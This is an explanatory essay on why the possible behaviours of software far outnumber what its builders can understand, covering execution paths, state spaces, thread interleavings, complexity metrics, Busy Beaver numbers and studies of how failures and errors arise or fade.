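# How the possible behaviours of complex software compare with what its builders can understand

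## What a program's behaviours are, and what it means to understand them

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out one after another. The same instructions can produce different results, depending on the data the program receives and what the machine has already stored. Programmers write the instructions without listing every combination of input and stored data, and all but the smallest programs have far too many combinations for anyone to go through. People therefore rely on software in circumstances that nobody, including its builders, has examined.

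Since a conference in 1968, computer scientists have openly discussed the gap between what software can do and what people can know about it. Several US government agencies now call this the *software understanding gap*. Any estimate of the gap depends on what counts as a behaviour and what counts as understanding.

### A program with eight paths

Suppose a swimming pool charges 12 euros for entry. Children pay 6 euros less, members 4 less, and anyone who arrives in the evening 3 less. In the programming language Python these rules fit into ten lines:

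```
 1  def fee(child, member, evening):
 2      price = 12
 3      if child:
 4          price = price - 6
 5      if member:
 6          price = price - 4
 7      if evening:
 8          price = price - 3
 9      print("Fee:", price)
10      return price
```

A program's *inputs* are the data it receives from outside, here three yes/no answers about the visitor. Its *state* is everything it has stored at one moment, including its position in the code. Position matters because the program may still discount a stored price of 12 at line 3, but at line 9 the machine prints it.

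An *execution path* is the sequence of instructions that the program follows in one run. Each `if` sends the run either through the indented line beneath it or past that line, and the three of them together allow eight paths. (Line 1 only names the program and its inputs.)

| Child | Member | Evening | Lines that run | Fee in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 12 |
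| no | no | yes | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 9 |
| no | yes | no | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 8 |
| no | yes | yes | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 |
| yes | no | no | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 3 |
| yes | yes | no | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | −1 |

The eight runs pass through sixty different states, if we count one state just before each line executes. Together they form the program's *state space*, the set of all states it could be in.

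A *behaviour* is what a program does in one run, given its inputs and its starting state. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport uses the word in much this way in *Computation And State Machines*, where a behaviour is the sequence of steps in a computation. In the pool example, each path has exactly one behaviour, but a small change would end that match. If line 2 fetched the day's price from a file, there would still be eight paths, but each would have a separate behaviour for every price the file might hold.

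The starting state matters once a program keeps data from one run to the next. If every tenth visit were free, what the same child pays on the same evening would depend on a count stored weeks earlier. Most software keeps data in this way. *The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, gives the example of a bank's software, which has to keep a record of a deposit.

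The last row of the table looks wrong, since the pool ends up owing a euro to any child member who comes in the evening. The fee falls below zero only when all three discounts apply. Whether this is a *bug* depends on the *specification*, a statement of what the program should and should not do. Python and the rules of arithmetic allow negative numbers, but the pool's manager surely expects that no fee is below zero, and may never have written that down.

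Ghormley and colleagues sort flaws in a similar way. Some, such as division by zero, violate rules of mathematics or computing, and engineers can build general protections against them. Others violate an expectation specific to one application or organisation, and finding them takes knowledge of that application. People can also disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. Remote phone tracking is a feature to a company following its vehicles and a vulnerability to a person worried about being found.

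### Knowing something about every run

Someone who has studied Python for a week can read line 6 and explain that members get 4 euros off. They can also predict a single run, such as a child member at noon paying 2 euros. Neither ability guarantees that they can answer a question about all the runs, such as whether the fee ever drops below zero. The pool's own programmer could presumably explain every line and work out any one visitor's fee, and still not know that the last row exists. The kind of understanding that matters for the gap is the ability to correctly answer a question about all of a program's runs.

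One can get the answer for the pool by filling in the table, but it is quicker to notice that all three discounts can apply to the same visitor and add up to 13, which is more than 12. This argument doesn't require checking individual paths, so it would work just as well for a calculator with thirty discounts, whose paths nobody could list. A huge number of behaviours therefore puts a program beyond understanding only when no way of finding the answer is much shorter than going through the cases.

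One bad run is enough to show that the fee can fall below zero, but showing that it never does means accounting for every possible run. Ghormley and colleagues note the same asymmetry in government work. Analysts who screen for malicious software can reject a program after one finding, but a team that vouches for a critical system fails if it misses a single dangerous behaviour.

The developers of the Therac-25, the first radiotherapy machine controlled by software, could read its code but did not understand it. Between 1985 and 1987, after treating many other patients safely, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six, some of whom died. The developers carefully reviewed the design and source code but could not explain what had happened. In 1986 the machine's technical support supervisor wrote that no malfunction of the Therac-25 and no operator error could have caused the damage.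 More patients died before the developers worked out what the software was doing.

The other confusion is to mistake a program's behaviour in one run for its behaviour in every run, as Volkswagen's diesel cars illustrate. The company programmed its engine software to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as speed, steering angle and time driven. The cars kept within the legal limits during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much. Researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. Ghormley and colleagues distinguish between asking whether a device can violate the standard "under any condition" and asking whether it does so "during this precisely defined test". The official tests gave regulators a correct answer only to the second question.

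Someone can understand a program in this sense well enough to answer one question about it without knowing everything else. The Sandia definition likewise requires only enough knowledge to answer a given question, though that knowledge must come from the software itself and not from its documentation or its maker's assurances. This standard is more modest than the word "understanding" might suggest, and it is fairer to builders.

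How often people account for every run of a program depends partly on their own limits. *Bounded rationality* is the social scientist Herbert Simon's view that people decide with limited information, time and computing power, and settle for what is good enough. A reviewer with an hour to spend on a changed program stops when the change looks right, before accounting for every run.

Understanding a program also depends on where its rules came from. A *learned system* is one whose rules came from training on data; no person wrote them. A large language model, for example, contains billions of numbers and no line that corresponds to `if member`.

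### From the software crisis to the understanding gap

The worry is decades old. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972) recalled that early programmers had struggled with slow machines and tiny memories, and that many expected better hardware to end their troubles. Hardware improved more than a thousandfold, but the profession found itself in what it called the software crisis. Dijkstra argued that ambition had grown in proportion to the machines, while programmers still had to work with a skull of "strictly limited size".

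Dijkstra was nevertheless optimistic because of *abstraction*, the use of a simpler description that leaves out detail judged irrelevant. He argued that abstraction lets a finite piece of reasoning cover a vast number of cases, as the sum of the discounts does for the pool. Others had suggested that the effort of designing a program must grow with the square of its length. Dijkstra thought that, with suitable abstractions, the effort to conceive or understand a program need grow no faster than its length, though he presented this as an assumption that experience had not yet disproved. He also forecast that before the 1970s were over, programmers would be able to build the kinds of systems that were then hardest to build, at a few percent of what they then cost and virtually without bugs.

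Fourteen years later, in *No Silver Bullet*, the American computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) was still writing about missed schedules, blown budgets and flawed products. Dijkstra's forecast had failed, but he had made it conditional on programmers limiting themselves to programs they could manage intellectually, so the failure is only weak evidence against his claim about effort.

Brooks explained the difficulty of software differently. He separated accidental difficulties, which come from clumsy languages and tools, from essential ones, which belong to the software itself, and he counted complexity as essential. Programmers who notice two similar parts merge them into one, so a larger program has more *different* parts. Because those parts interact, the complexity of the whole grows much faster than its size. Computers have a very large number of states, and he reckoned that software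 systems have orders of magnitude more. He attributed unreliability to the difficulty of "enumerating, much less understanding" all those states.

The two men nearly contradict each other on abstraction. Brooks warned that a description that abstracts away a program's complexity often abstracts away its essence. He thought physicists can simplify because they have faith in underlying unifying principles, whereas much of a programmer's complexity is arbitrary and comes from human institutions and other systems that the software has to fit.

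Suppose the pool's committee decides that child members get no evening discount. No visitor can then get the full 13 in discounts, so that sum is no longer a reliable guide to the lowest fee, which is now 2 euros. With a few dozen such exceptions, each with its own history, there might be no way to understand the program that is much shorter than working through the combinations. Neither man measured how the effort of understanding grows with a program's length, and I doubt that a single answer would fit both tidy and untidy programs. The disagreement depends on how much of the detail in real software follows from some common reason that a short argument could use.

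The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the problem in *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), written with the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Pentagon office for research and engineering. The report defines software understanding as the practice of constructing and assessing software-controlled systems to verify that they are functional, safe and secure in all conditions, "normal, abnormal, and hostile". The gap arises when manufacturers and developers build software that greatly exceeds their ability to understand it. AI systems count as software throughout.

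Other uses of the term are looser. Ghormley and colleagues, writing two months later, sometimes mean the gap between a nation's dependence on software, much of it bought from outside suppliers, and its capacity to check that software. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026), a short notice from the agency's safety office, describes a difference in pace between development and rigorous verification. These gaps can differ in size, since a manufacturer might understand its product thoroughly while its customers cannot check what it tells them.

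The Sandia group once received a request from an official to check several interconnected commercial applications for vulnerabilities, malware, backdoors and security flaws in less than a week, before they were installed. According to Ghormley and colleagues, a complete assessment of that scope typically takes several experts more than a year, and even then comes nowhere near a guarantee.

The evidence for the overall size of the gap is much weaker. The agencies say the gap is growing at an accelerating rate, but they support this with a list of serious incidents, and the Sandia chart of two diverging curves is a conceptual sketch that isn't based on measurements. The closest thing to trend data comes from the US national database of software vulnerabilities, which received more than 25,000 reports in 2022, after two decades of average growth above 15 percent a year. But that count would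 also rise if there were more software or more people looking for vulnerabilities.

### Why there might be a gap at all

One explanation is that each addition to a program can multiply its possible behaviours while only adding to the work of writing it. This is close to Brooks's view. Ghormley and colleagues say that even a modest program typically has many orders of magnitude more possible states than the universe has atoms. If this multiplication were the whole explanation, cleverer readers and bigger budgets would only slightly increase how much of a program's behaviour its builders could understand, except where a short argument covers the cases.

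Another explanation for the gap is that people are limited. Dijkstra called brainpower "by far our scarcest resource", and the Sandia group adds that few experts can take finished software apart and that their number cannot grow to match the need. On this account, the gap would shrink if machines took over enough of the reading, even if programs had as many behaviours as they do now.

CISA and its partners give a third explanation, that decades of investment in producing software were not matched by investment in analysing it. Support for this comes largely from a March 2023 workshop that drew on 18 government groups and federally funded research centres. The great majority of the specialists there thought that the ability to understand software could improve ten- to hundredfold and that many of the obstacles were not technical. Ghormley and colleagues concluded that funding was at least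 ten times too low. These opinions are informed, but they come from people who work in the field that would receive the money. The government had given the subject some attention, though. DARPA alone had started ten programmes on mathematically provable methods in the twelve years before the agencies' report.

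## How the possible behaviours multiply as a program grows

The pool program has eight paths because each of its three discounts may or may not apply, whatever happens with the other two. A fourth discount of the same kind, say for visitors who come by bicycle, would take two more lines of code, making the program a fifth longer but doubling the number of paths. A reader can see these branches in the code, but memory, repeated inputs and timing can multiply behaviours without making the code any longer.

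### Branches and loops

A program with *n* branches of this kind, one after another, has 2ⁿ paths. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, used this arithmetic to argue against the common practice of limiting the length of pieces of software to keep them testable. The limit was 50 lines at IBM and two pages at the engineering firm TRW. McCabe imagined a 50-line program consisting of 25 `if` statements in a row, which could have as many as 33.5 million paths. Testing one path per second would take more than a year. With 50 `if` statements in 100 lines, it would take about 36 million years.

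These figures assume that every combination of outcomes can occur. Suppose instead that each of the 25 statements compares a visitor's age with a different limit: under 4, under 5, under 6 and so on. The visitor's age falls into one of 26 ranges, and that range determines the result of all 25 comparisons, so the program has only 26 possible paths. Most real code lies between these extremes, because some of its conditions depend on others. For *n* simple branches in a row, 2ⁿ is therefore the maximum number of paths, and the actual number can be far lower.

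Having fewer paths does not always make a program easier to understand, either. If the programmer writes the committee's exception for child members into the condition on line 7, the pool program has seven paths instead of eight, but the short argument about its lowest fee no longer works.

Loops, which repeat a group of instructions, multiply paths much faster. Suppose the pool's computer works out the fee for everyone in a queue. The program can take any of the eight paths for each visitor, so a queue of *k* people allows 8ᵏ paths, which is 4,096 for four people and more than a billion for ten. The code is the same length in both cases. The number of paths is unlimited if the queue can be any length. McCabe called this a "nasty problem" for anyone who hoped to measure programs by counting their paths.

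### Memory, inputs and settings

A computer stores data in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A program with *b* bits of memory can therefore hold up to 2ᵇ different arrangements of data, and each extra bit doubles the number. In the Sandia comparison between program states and atoms, a program needs very little memory to have more possible states than there are atoms. A usual estimate for the observable universe is around 10⁸⁰ atoms, and 266 bits have more arrangements than that. Thirty-four letters of plain text take up 272 bits. One kilobyte, which is tiny by the standards of modern devices, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ arrangements.

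This is also an upper limit. A 64-bit slot for the pool's price can hold more than 18 quintillion different numbers, but the program only ever stores eight of them there. Many programs also store data without acting on its content. A program that saves a visitor's name and prints it on a card does essentially the same thing for every name, unless the name is too long for the card.

When a program takes *k* inputs in succession, each chosen from *m* options, there are mᵏ possible sequences. A ticket machine with 12 keys allows about 62 billion sequences of ten presses. The machine stores earlier presses, so the effect of the tenth may depend on the nine before it. If it stored nothing between presses, 12 trials would cover everything it could do.

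Optional settings multiply the number of different programs that can be built from the same code, before any of them is run. The Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, has well over ten thousand options that people can set when they build it. These determine, among other things, which hardware it supports and which security features it has. Thirty-three independent yes/no options would be enough to give every person alive a different kernel. With ten thousand, the number of possible kernels would be 3,011 digits long.

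The exact number of possible Linux kernels is hard to state, because some options require or exclude others, which removes combinations, while many add combinations by also letting a feature be built as a module that the kernel can load later. In any case, Linux's maintainers can build and run only a minute share of the kernels their code allows.

### Programs that do several things at once

A *thread* is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program and can share memory with them. For example, threads let a program accept a mouse click while it loads a page. The order in which their steps take effect depends on timing that the programmer usually doesn't control, so the program can behave differently even with the same inputs and starting state.

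To count the possible orders, take *k* threads of *n* steps each. If the steps could come in any order at all, there would be (kn)! arrangements, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to kn. But each thread has to keep its own steps in sequence. Only one of the n! arrangements of a thread's steps does that, so we divide by n! once for every thread:

(kn)! / (n!)ᵏ

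Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Adding a third ten-step thread makes the program 50% longer and raises the number of possible orders to about 5.55 trillion.

Even two steps per thread can produce a wrong result. Suppose the pool has two turnstiles that keep a shared count of the people inside. When someone enters, the turnstile reads the count, then writes back a number one higher. If two people enter at about the same time, the four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one turnstile finishes before the other starts, and the count goes up by two. In the other four, both turnstiles read the old count before either has written a new one, so both write the same number and the count goes up by only one.

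Although four of the six orders are bad, the error may happen far less than two-thirds of the time. The turnstiles may need only a millionth of a second, in which case visitors will almost never arrive close enough together to cause it. A fault like this can stay hidden for years and then fail to reappear when a programmer repeats the visits that caused it.

Two threads that share no data give the same final result in all 184,756 orders, so their programmer can ignore the order. Independence therefore has the opposite effect on threads from the one it has on branches. Where threads do share data, programmers can use a *lock*, which makes one turnstile wait until the other has finished. This leaves two of the six orders, both correct. The formula is therefore most useful as a warning about threads that share data without such protection.

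### What growth costs the people who write the code

The effort of writing software grows much more slowly than the number of its possible behaviours. The American engineer Barry Boehm's COCOMO model, a 1981 formula for estimating the cost of software projects, estimates effort as a × sizeᵇ, where size is the length of the code and *a* and *b* depend on the type of project. The exponent *b* runs from 1.05 for small teams doing familiar work to 1.20 for software under tight constraints, such as an aircraft's control system. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the estimated effort by between 2.07 and 2.30.

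Doubling the number of independent branches squares the number of paths, since 2²ⁿ is 2ⁿ times 2ⁿ. The table shows McCabe's imaginary program with 25, 50 and 100 branches, with the effort of writing the 25-branch version set at 1.

| Branches | Possible paths | Effort if b = 1.05 | Effort if b = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.5 million | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.07 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4.29 | 5.28 |

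The two sides of the table are not quite comparable. COCOMO estimates what teams spend on software, including whatever testing they choose to do, and those teams don't examine every path. A manager can therefore use it to estimate what a program will cost to build, but not what it would cost to understand all of the program's runs.

Some evidence also suggests that the work grows faster when measured against the complexity of the problem rather than the finished code. In *Sorting out Software Complexity*, Glass revives a forgotten result from a 1979 experiment by S. N. Woodfield, in which a 25 percent increase in the complexity of a problem went with a 100 percent increase in the complexity of its software solution. Glass calls this growth exponential, but if every further 25 percent increase doubled the solution's complexity again, the growth would strictly follow a power law. A problem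 twice as complex would then need a solution about 8.6 times as complex, slightly more than the cube of two.

That is much steeper than COCOMO, and it may explain why experienced programmers find Boehm's exponents optimistic for their own work. It is also a long extrapolation from one experiment. The factor of 8.6 is still far smaller than the factor of 33.5 million in the second row of the table, and the square law that Dijkstra rejected would give a factor of four. On any of these estimates, a team can write a program with far more paths than it could ever go through.

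### Adding branches up or multiplying them

Engineers can measure a program's complexity by either kind of growth, and McCabe chose the slower one. To calculate what he called *cyclomatic complexity*, he represented a program as a graph, with a point for each block of instructions and an arrow for each possible move from one block to another. For a single piece of code, the measure is the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. In well-structured code, this equals the number of yes/no decisions plus one, so the pool program scores 4 and the program with 25 `if` statements scores 26.

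The score is the number of basic paths that combine to produce all the others. McCabe considered using the total number of paths but found it impractical, partly because of loops. The score of several modules together is the sum of their separate scores. He advised programmers to keep each module to 10 or less, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical", and made an exception for long lists of alternatives.

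A module with a McCabe score of 10 has nine decisions. It has ten possible paths if all nine compare the same age with different limits, but 512 if they are independent and come one after another. The score may still be a fair guide to which code will cause trouble. McCabe once analysed 24 subroutines from a large graphics system and found scores as high as 64. The project's members then told him that they had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, and their own ranking by reliability closely matched his ranking by complexity. This is suggestive, but because the subroutines were all chosen for being troublesome, it can't show how often complicated code works perfectly well.

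The software engineer Brian Nejmeh wanted a measure closer to the number of paths a tester would face. In *NPATH*, Nejmeh (1988) proposed counting the *acyclic* paths through a function, which use no arrow in the graph more than once. NPATH multiplies the counts of statements that follow one another and adds the counts of alternatives. Each `if` in the pool program contributes a factor of two, for a total of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. NPATH counts all 33.5 million paths in McCabe's 50-line example.

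But NPATH doesn't always give the right number of paths. *The ACPATH Metric* (Bagnara, Bagnara and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short C function that checks whether conditions *a*, *b* and *c* all hold, then tests *d* if they do and *e* if they don't. The computer stops checking at the first condition that fails, so there is one way to pass the check and three ways to fail it. Each of these four leads to a test with two outcomes, which makes eight paths. Nejmeh's rules give six, because they add the paths through the check to the paths after it instead of multiplying them. The rules give too many paths in other cases, such as loops that the program can leave early.

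Bagnara and colleagues prove that, for graphs in general, counting these paths exactly is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, a large family for which most computer scientists expect no fast method to exist. For ordinary code, however, their own measure gives the exact number quickly, provided that the function contains no `goto` that jumps backwards and no jump into a loop from outside it. Most coding standards forbid backward jumps.

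Loops are a more serious limitation, since NPATH allows for a loop running once or not at all. Bang, Aydin and Bultan (2015), in *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs*, replace the single number with a formula for how many paths a program has within *n* steps, where a step is one arrow in the graph. They compare three small functions from Java's standard library:

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | NPATH | Paths within n steps |
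|---|---|---|---|
| `rangeCheck`, with branches but no loop | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `reset`, with two simple loops in a row | 3 | 4 | about 0.12n² + 1.25n + 3 |
| `binarySearch0`, with branches inside a loop | 4 | 4 | about 6.86 × 1.17ⁿ, plus smaller terms |

The older measures give the three functions similar scores, but within a hundred steps `reset` has roughly 1,300 paths and `binarySearch0` has tens of millions. These counts are upper limits, because the method ignores what the conditions test and so may include impossible paths.

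The last function also shows that the growth in paths depends on what it is measured against. The function looks for a number in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry, discarding the half where the number can't be, and repeating this on what remains. A list of 1,000 different entries takes at most ten rounds. The function can find the number in any of 1,000 places, or find that it is missing from any of 1,001 gaps, so it has 2,001 possible paths for that list, and a tester could go through them all in a moment. The number of paths roughly doubles with each extra round, but the list has to double in length to add a round, so the paths grow only about as fast as the list.

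### Between two tried inputs

The large number of possible cases matters more in software because a few of them are not a reliable guide to the rest. In other fields, engineers often can rely on a few cases. If a bridge holds a light load and a heavy one, it will also hold the infinitely many weights in between, other things being equal. Ghormley and colleagues point out that this reasoning depends on the bridge being *continuous*, meaning that a slight change in the load causes a slight change in the response. Software is *discrete*, so its response can jump from one input to the next. They give the example of a login screen that rejects both "Aardvark" and "Zythophile". It may still accept a word between them in the dictionary, because that word may be the password.

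A password is a deliberate jump, but programmers also create jumps by accident. Suppose the pool replaces its child discount with one price for visitors under 12 and another for visitors over 12. If a programmer copies those words into code, the program will charge 11-year-olds and 13-year-olds correctly but have no price for 12-year-olds. Tests at ages 11 and 13 would not reveal the mistake.

Someone who can read the code may notice that no instruction treats 40-year-olds differently from 41-year-olds, and rightly conclude that one trial is enough for both. Trials alone couldn't justify that conclusion, because a trial at 40 could give the same result even if the program did something bizarre at 41.

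Data that a program keeps between runs makes its behaviour harder to predict, because anyone inferring one run from another has to match the stored data as well as the input. Ghormley and colleagues add that even an application that keeps nothing between runs depends on an operating system that does.

A very small difference in stored data can have a large effect. In the 2000s, US regulators received more than 6,200 complaints about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars with software-controlled throttles. NASA engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of the code and found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause such incidents. Ghormley and colleagues recount that investigators in a case connected with later lawsuits reported that changing a single bit could stop one of the tasks the software runs continuously. The investigators estimated that there were tens of millions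 of untested combinations of stopped tasks.

A count of that order is less surprising than it sounds, because 25 tasks that can each be running or stopped have 33.5 million combinations. It doesn't establish that a stopped task caused any particular crash, and the Sandia report links the two more firmly than the evidence it cites supports. The case does illustrate how experts can examine code at length and still leave most combinations of a system's parts unexplored.

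### Short programs with no computable time limit

All the counts so far follow a formula, however large the results. The running time of programs has no such formula, and a mathematical game called the Busy Beaver shows how quickly formulas fail. The Hungarian-American mathematician Tibor Radó invented the game in 1962. It uses *Turing machines*, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Each machine follows a short list of rules. A rule has one entry for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1, and each entry specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which rule to use next. An entry can also stop the machine.

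Specialists call these rules "states". Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) calls them rules. This avoids confusion with the state of a running program, which includes everything on the tape.

The *n*th Busy Beaver number is the most steps that any machine with *n* rules takes before it stops, starting on a tape full of zeros. Machines that run forever are excluded. The first four numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870.

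Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for that long in 1989, but it took another 35 years to prove that no five-rule machine runs longer before stopping. There are about 16.7 trillion five-rule machines, since each has ten entries with 21 possibilities per entry. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) reduced these to 181,385,789 to examine and proved whether each one stops. The proof checker Coq verified the whole argument in 2024. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), other contributors finished translating the proof for a second checker, Lean, in July 2026, and Anthropic's AI model Claude did much of the work.

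The proof gives some support to both Dijkstra and Brooks. General methods settled nearly all the machines. Most of these methods replace the exact set of situations that a machine can reach with a larger, simpler set, then show that the machine doesn't stop in any situation in the larger set. This is the same kind of shortcut as adding up the pool's discounts. One such method settled more than 99.87 percent of the machines that remained after the simple loops.

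Blanchard and colleagues had to work far harder to understand some very short programs than anyone would to write them. Thirteen machines could not be handled by any general method, and each needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps without an evident pattern before it settles into an endless loop. A computer that simulated a trillion steps a second would take over 10³² years to get there. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq, although the machine's instruction table has only ten entries.

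With six rules, even writing down the running time is difficult. Mathematicians use a double arrow for towers of powers. 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms. In June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys found a six-rule machine that stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. In this number, the value of a tower of eight tens is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second is the height of a third. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed this as the record in November 2026. The true sixth value could be larger. At the end of October 2026, 1,303 six-rule machines remained undecided, and some of them involve types of number problem that mathematicians find extremely hard.

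No formula that a computer can work out gives a limit that is always large enough, however many arrows it contains. Suppose one did, so that for any number of rules we could calculate a number of steps that no machine exceeds if it ever stops. We could then run any given machine for that many steps, and if it was still going, we would know that it would never stop. This would settle the question for every Turing machine, but the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do so. Aaronson (2021) writes in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* that the Busy Beaver numbers grow "faster than any computable function".

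The argument relies on the endless tape. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so a program that receives no further input and runs for more steps than it has possible states must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever. The size of the memory therefore limits how long such a program can run before it stops or starts repeating itself. If the program has one kilobyte to store everything, including its position in the code, the limit is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps.

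## Which of the possible behaviours matter in practice

A routine that sorts 20 different numbers can receive them in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tried a billion orders a second would need 77 years to go through them. But for every order, the routine returns the same numbers arranged from smallest to largest, and anyone who knows this one fact can predict the result for any list.

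Large programs might be as manageable as much smaller ones if most of their behaviours are similar, or if the unusual ones almost never occur. Several research groups have found evidence for this, but it is less reassuring when a program runs very often or someone is trying to break it.

### The shortest accurate description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list would reproduce them. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

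A program's behaviour can be written as a table that gives its output for every possible input. The sorting routine's table has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rows, but a few lines of code can generate it. Most large tables have no such short description. A table with an arbitrary yes or no for each of 2⁴⁰ inputs takes up 137 gigabytes, and fewer than one in a thousand of these tables could be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. The programs that people write by hand are all exceptions, since their code is a short and complete description of what they do.

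But code can be a short description and still not help people work out the answers they need, as the hardest five-rule Turing machines show. And no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so a team can't use it to find out how simple its software really is.

Exceptions make a description longer. Suppose a mistake makes the sorting routine fail for exactly one of the 20! possible input orders. The one-sentence description is now false, and an accurate one must identify that order, which takes only about 61 bits, or roughly eight letters of text. But a routine with millions of unrelated exceptions would have no short description. The number of exceptions in real software therefore matters, as does how often people run into them.

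### Failures that need only a few conditions

Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that required two conditions, an altitude adjustment of 0 metres and a flow volume below 2.2 litres per minute. The pool's negative fee requires three conditions, so four well-chosen visitors could cover every pair of answers without revealing it.

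Most of the failures covered in Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. The results are for medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security software and part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The medical figures draw on 15 years of product recalls, and the NASA figures come from a 2004 paper by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, but the other errors arose naturally.

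If this pattern holds widely, far fewer cases matter than are possible. Ten thousand independent yes/no options, for example, have only about 200 million pairs of settings, and any single configuration contains a quarter of them.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, states the finding strongly: "All or nearly all failures involve only 1 to 6 factors". Kuhn had earlier called the data "certainly not conclusive", which seems closer to what they can support. A failure is recorded this way only if someone notices it and works out the cause. A failure that needed nine conditions would probably occur less often, and users might dismiss it as an unexplained crash. Faults that depend on timing, like the miscount at the pool's two turnstiles, are also hard to express as a number of settings. The studies are a good guide to the failures people meet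 in normal use of finished products, but a much weaker guide to failures nobody has met yet.

### Errors that fade before the output

Dijkstra warned that changing a single bit in software can have the most drastic consequences, but in one experiment most small changes left the program's output correct. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) disturbed ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines while they were running. In each run they changed one value at one moment, either by adding 1 to a whole number or by switching a value between true and false. The final output was still fully correct in 67.76 percent of the 2,917,701 disturbed runs.

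One of the ten programs was *quicksort*, a popular sorting method. It picks one item from a list, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, and then does the same with each side. Any item can be the dividing point, so a disturbance that makes the program pick a different one changes the steps it takes but not the result. Quicksort still sorted its lists correctly in 77 percent of the runs in which Danglot and colleagues added 1 to a number. They did this at 41 places in the code, and the result was always right at 19 of them and always wrong at three. When they reversed conditions instead, quicksort gave the right answer 47 percent of the time.

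Other programs differed widely. One that finds the edges of objects in pictures survived 94 percent of the number changes, partly because it averages the brightness of neighbouring points, which can smooth out a small error. MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a text, survived only 29 percent of the number changes and less than 1 percent of the reversed conditions. This is expected, because such a fingerprint is meant to change completely when the text changes slightly.

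Danglot and colleagues warn that their figures may be too high, because some disturbances seemed harmless only with the inputs they had chosen. In MD5, for example, they could cut one loop short without changing the fingerprint of a 100-character text, but the same disturbance gave a wrong result for a text of 10,000 characters. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that software often tolerates random, permanent changes to its code, but likewise acknowledges that inadequate tests could inflate its estimates.

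Errors fade partly because computers constantly discard information. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, point out that when a computer adds 99 and 1, the answer is the same as for 98 plus 2, so it doesn't show which numbers were added. A long chain of operations gives an error many opportunities to disappear. They generated ten random formulas, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications, and in each replaced a randomly chosen piece with another. They compared the results for 1,001 input values. In nine formulas, no result changed. In the tenth, where the replaced piece was closest to the final result, 26 of the 1,001 results changed, all by tiny amounts.

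A huge random formula is not much like a program written for a purpose, and Langdon and colleagues extend their result to software largely by analogy. However, Langdon's *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* reports a similar pattern in altered code. More than 53 percent of the altered versions compiled and gave identical output. Excluding errors that the software itself detected, almost no change more than 30 nested functions deep affected the output.

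Errors caused by real bugs seem to vanish much less often. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) compared the values stored by faulty and corrected versions of the same code. It used 386 real bugs from six Java projects and aimed for 1,000 different runs per bug. When small pieces of code ran in isolation, virtually no error corrupted the stored data and then vanished before the piece finished. For 1,125 planted bugs, the rate was 3.7 percent. In a complete program, a tool that shortens JavaScript code, the rate was 11.4 percent for 132 of the real bugs. Earlier studies, most of which used planted bugs, had reported rates from 7.4 to 78 percent.

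Two differences may help explain why these bugs did so much more damage than the disturbances in Danglot's experiment. Danglot and colleagues changed a value once per run, whereas a bug can do harm every time the program reaches it. A collection like this also contains only bugs that somebody noticed, so it probably leaves out those whose effects almost always fade. The research on fading is therefore more reassuring about a brief hardware glitch in a picture-processing program than about a programmer's mistake in a payroll system.

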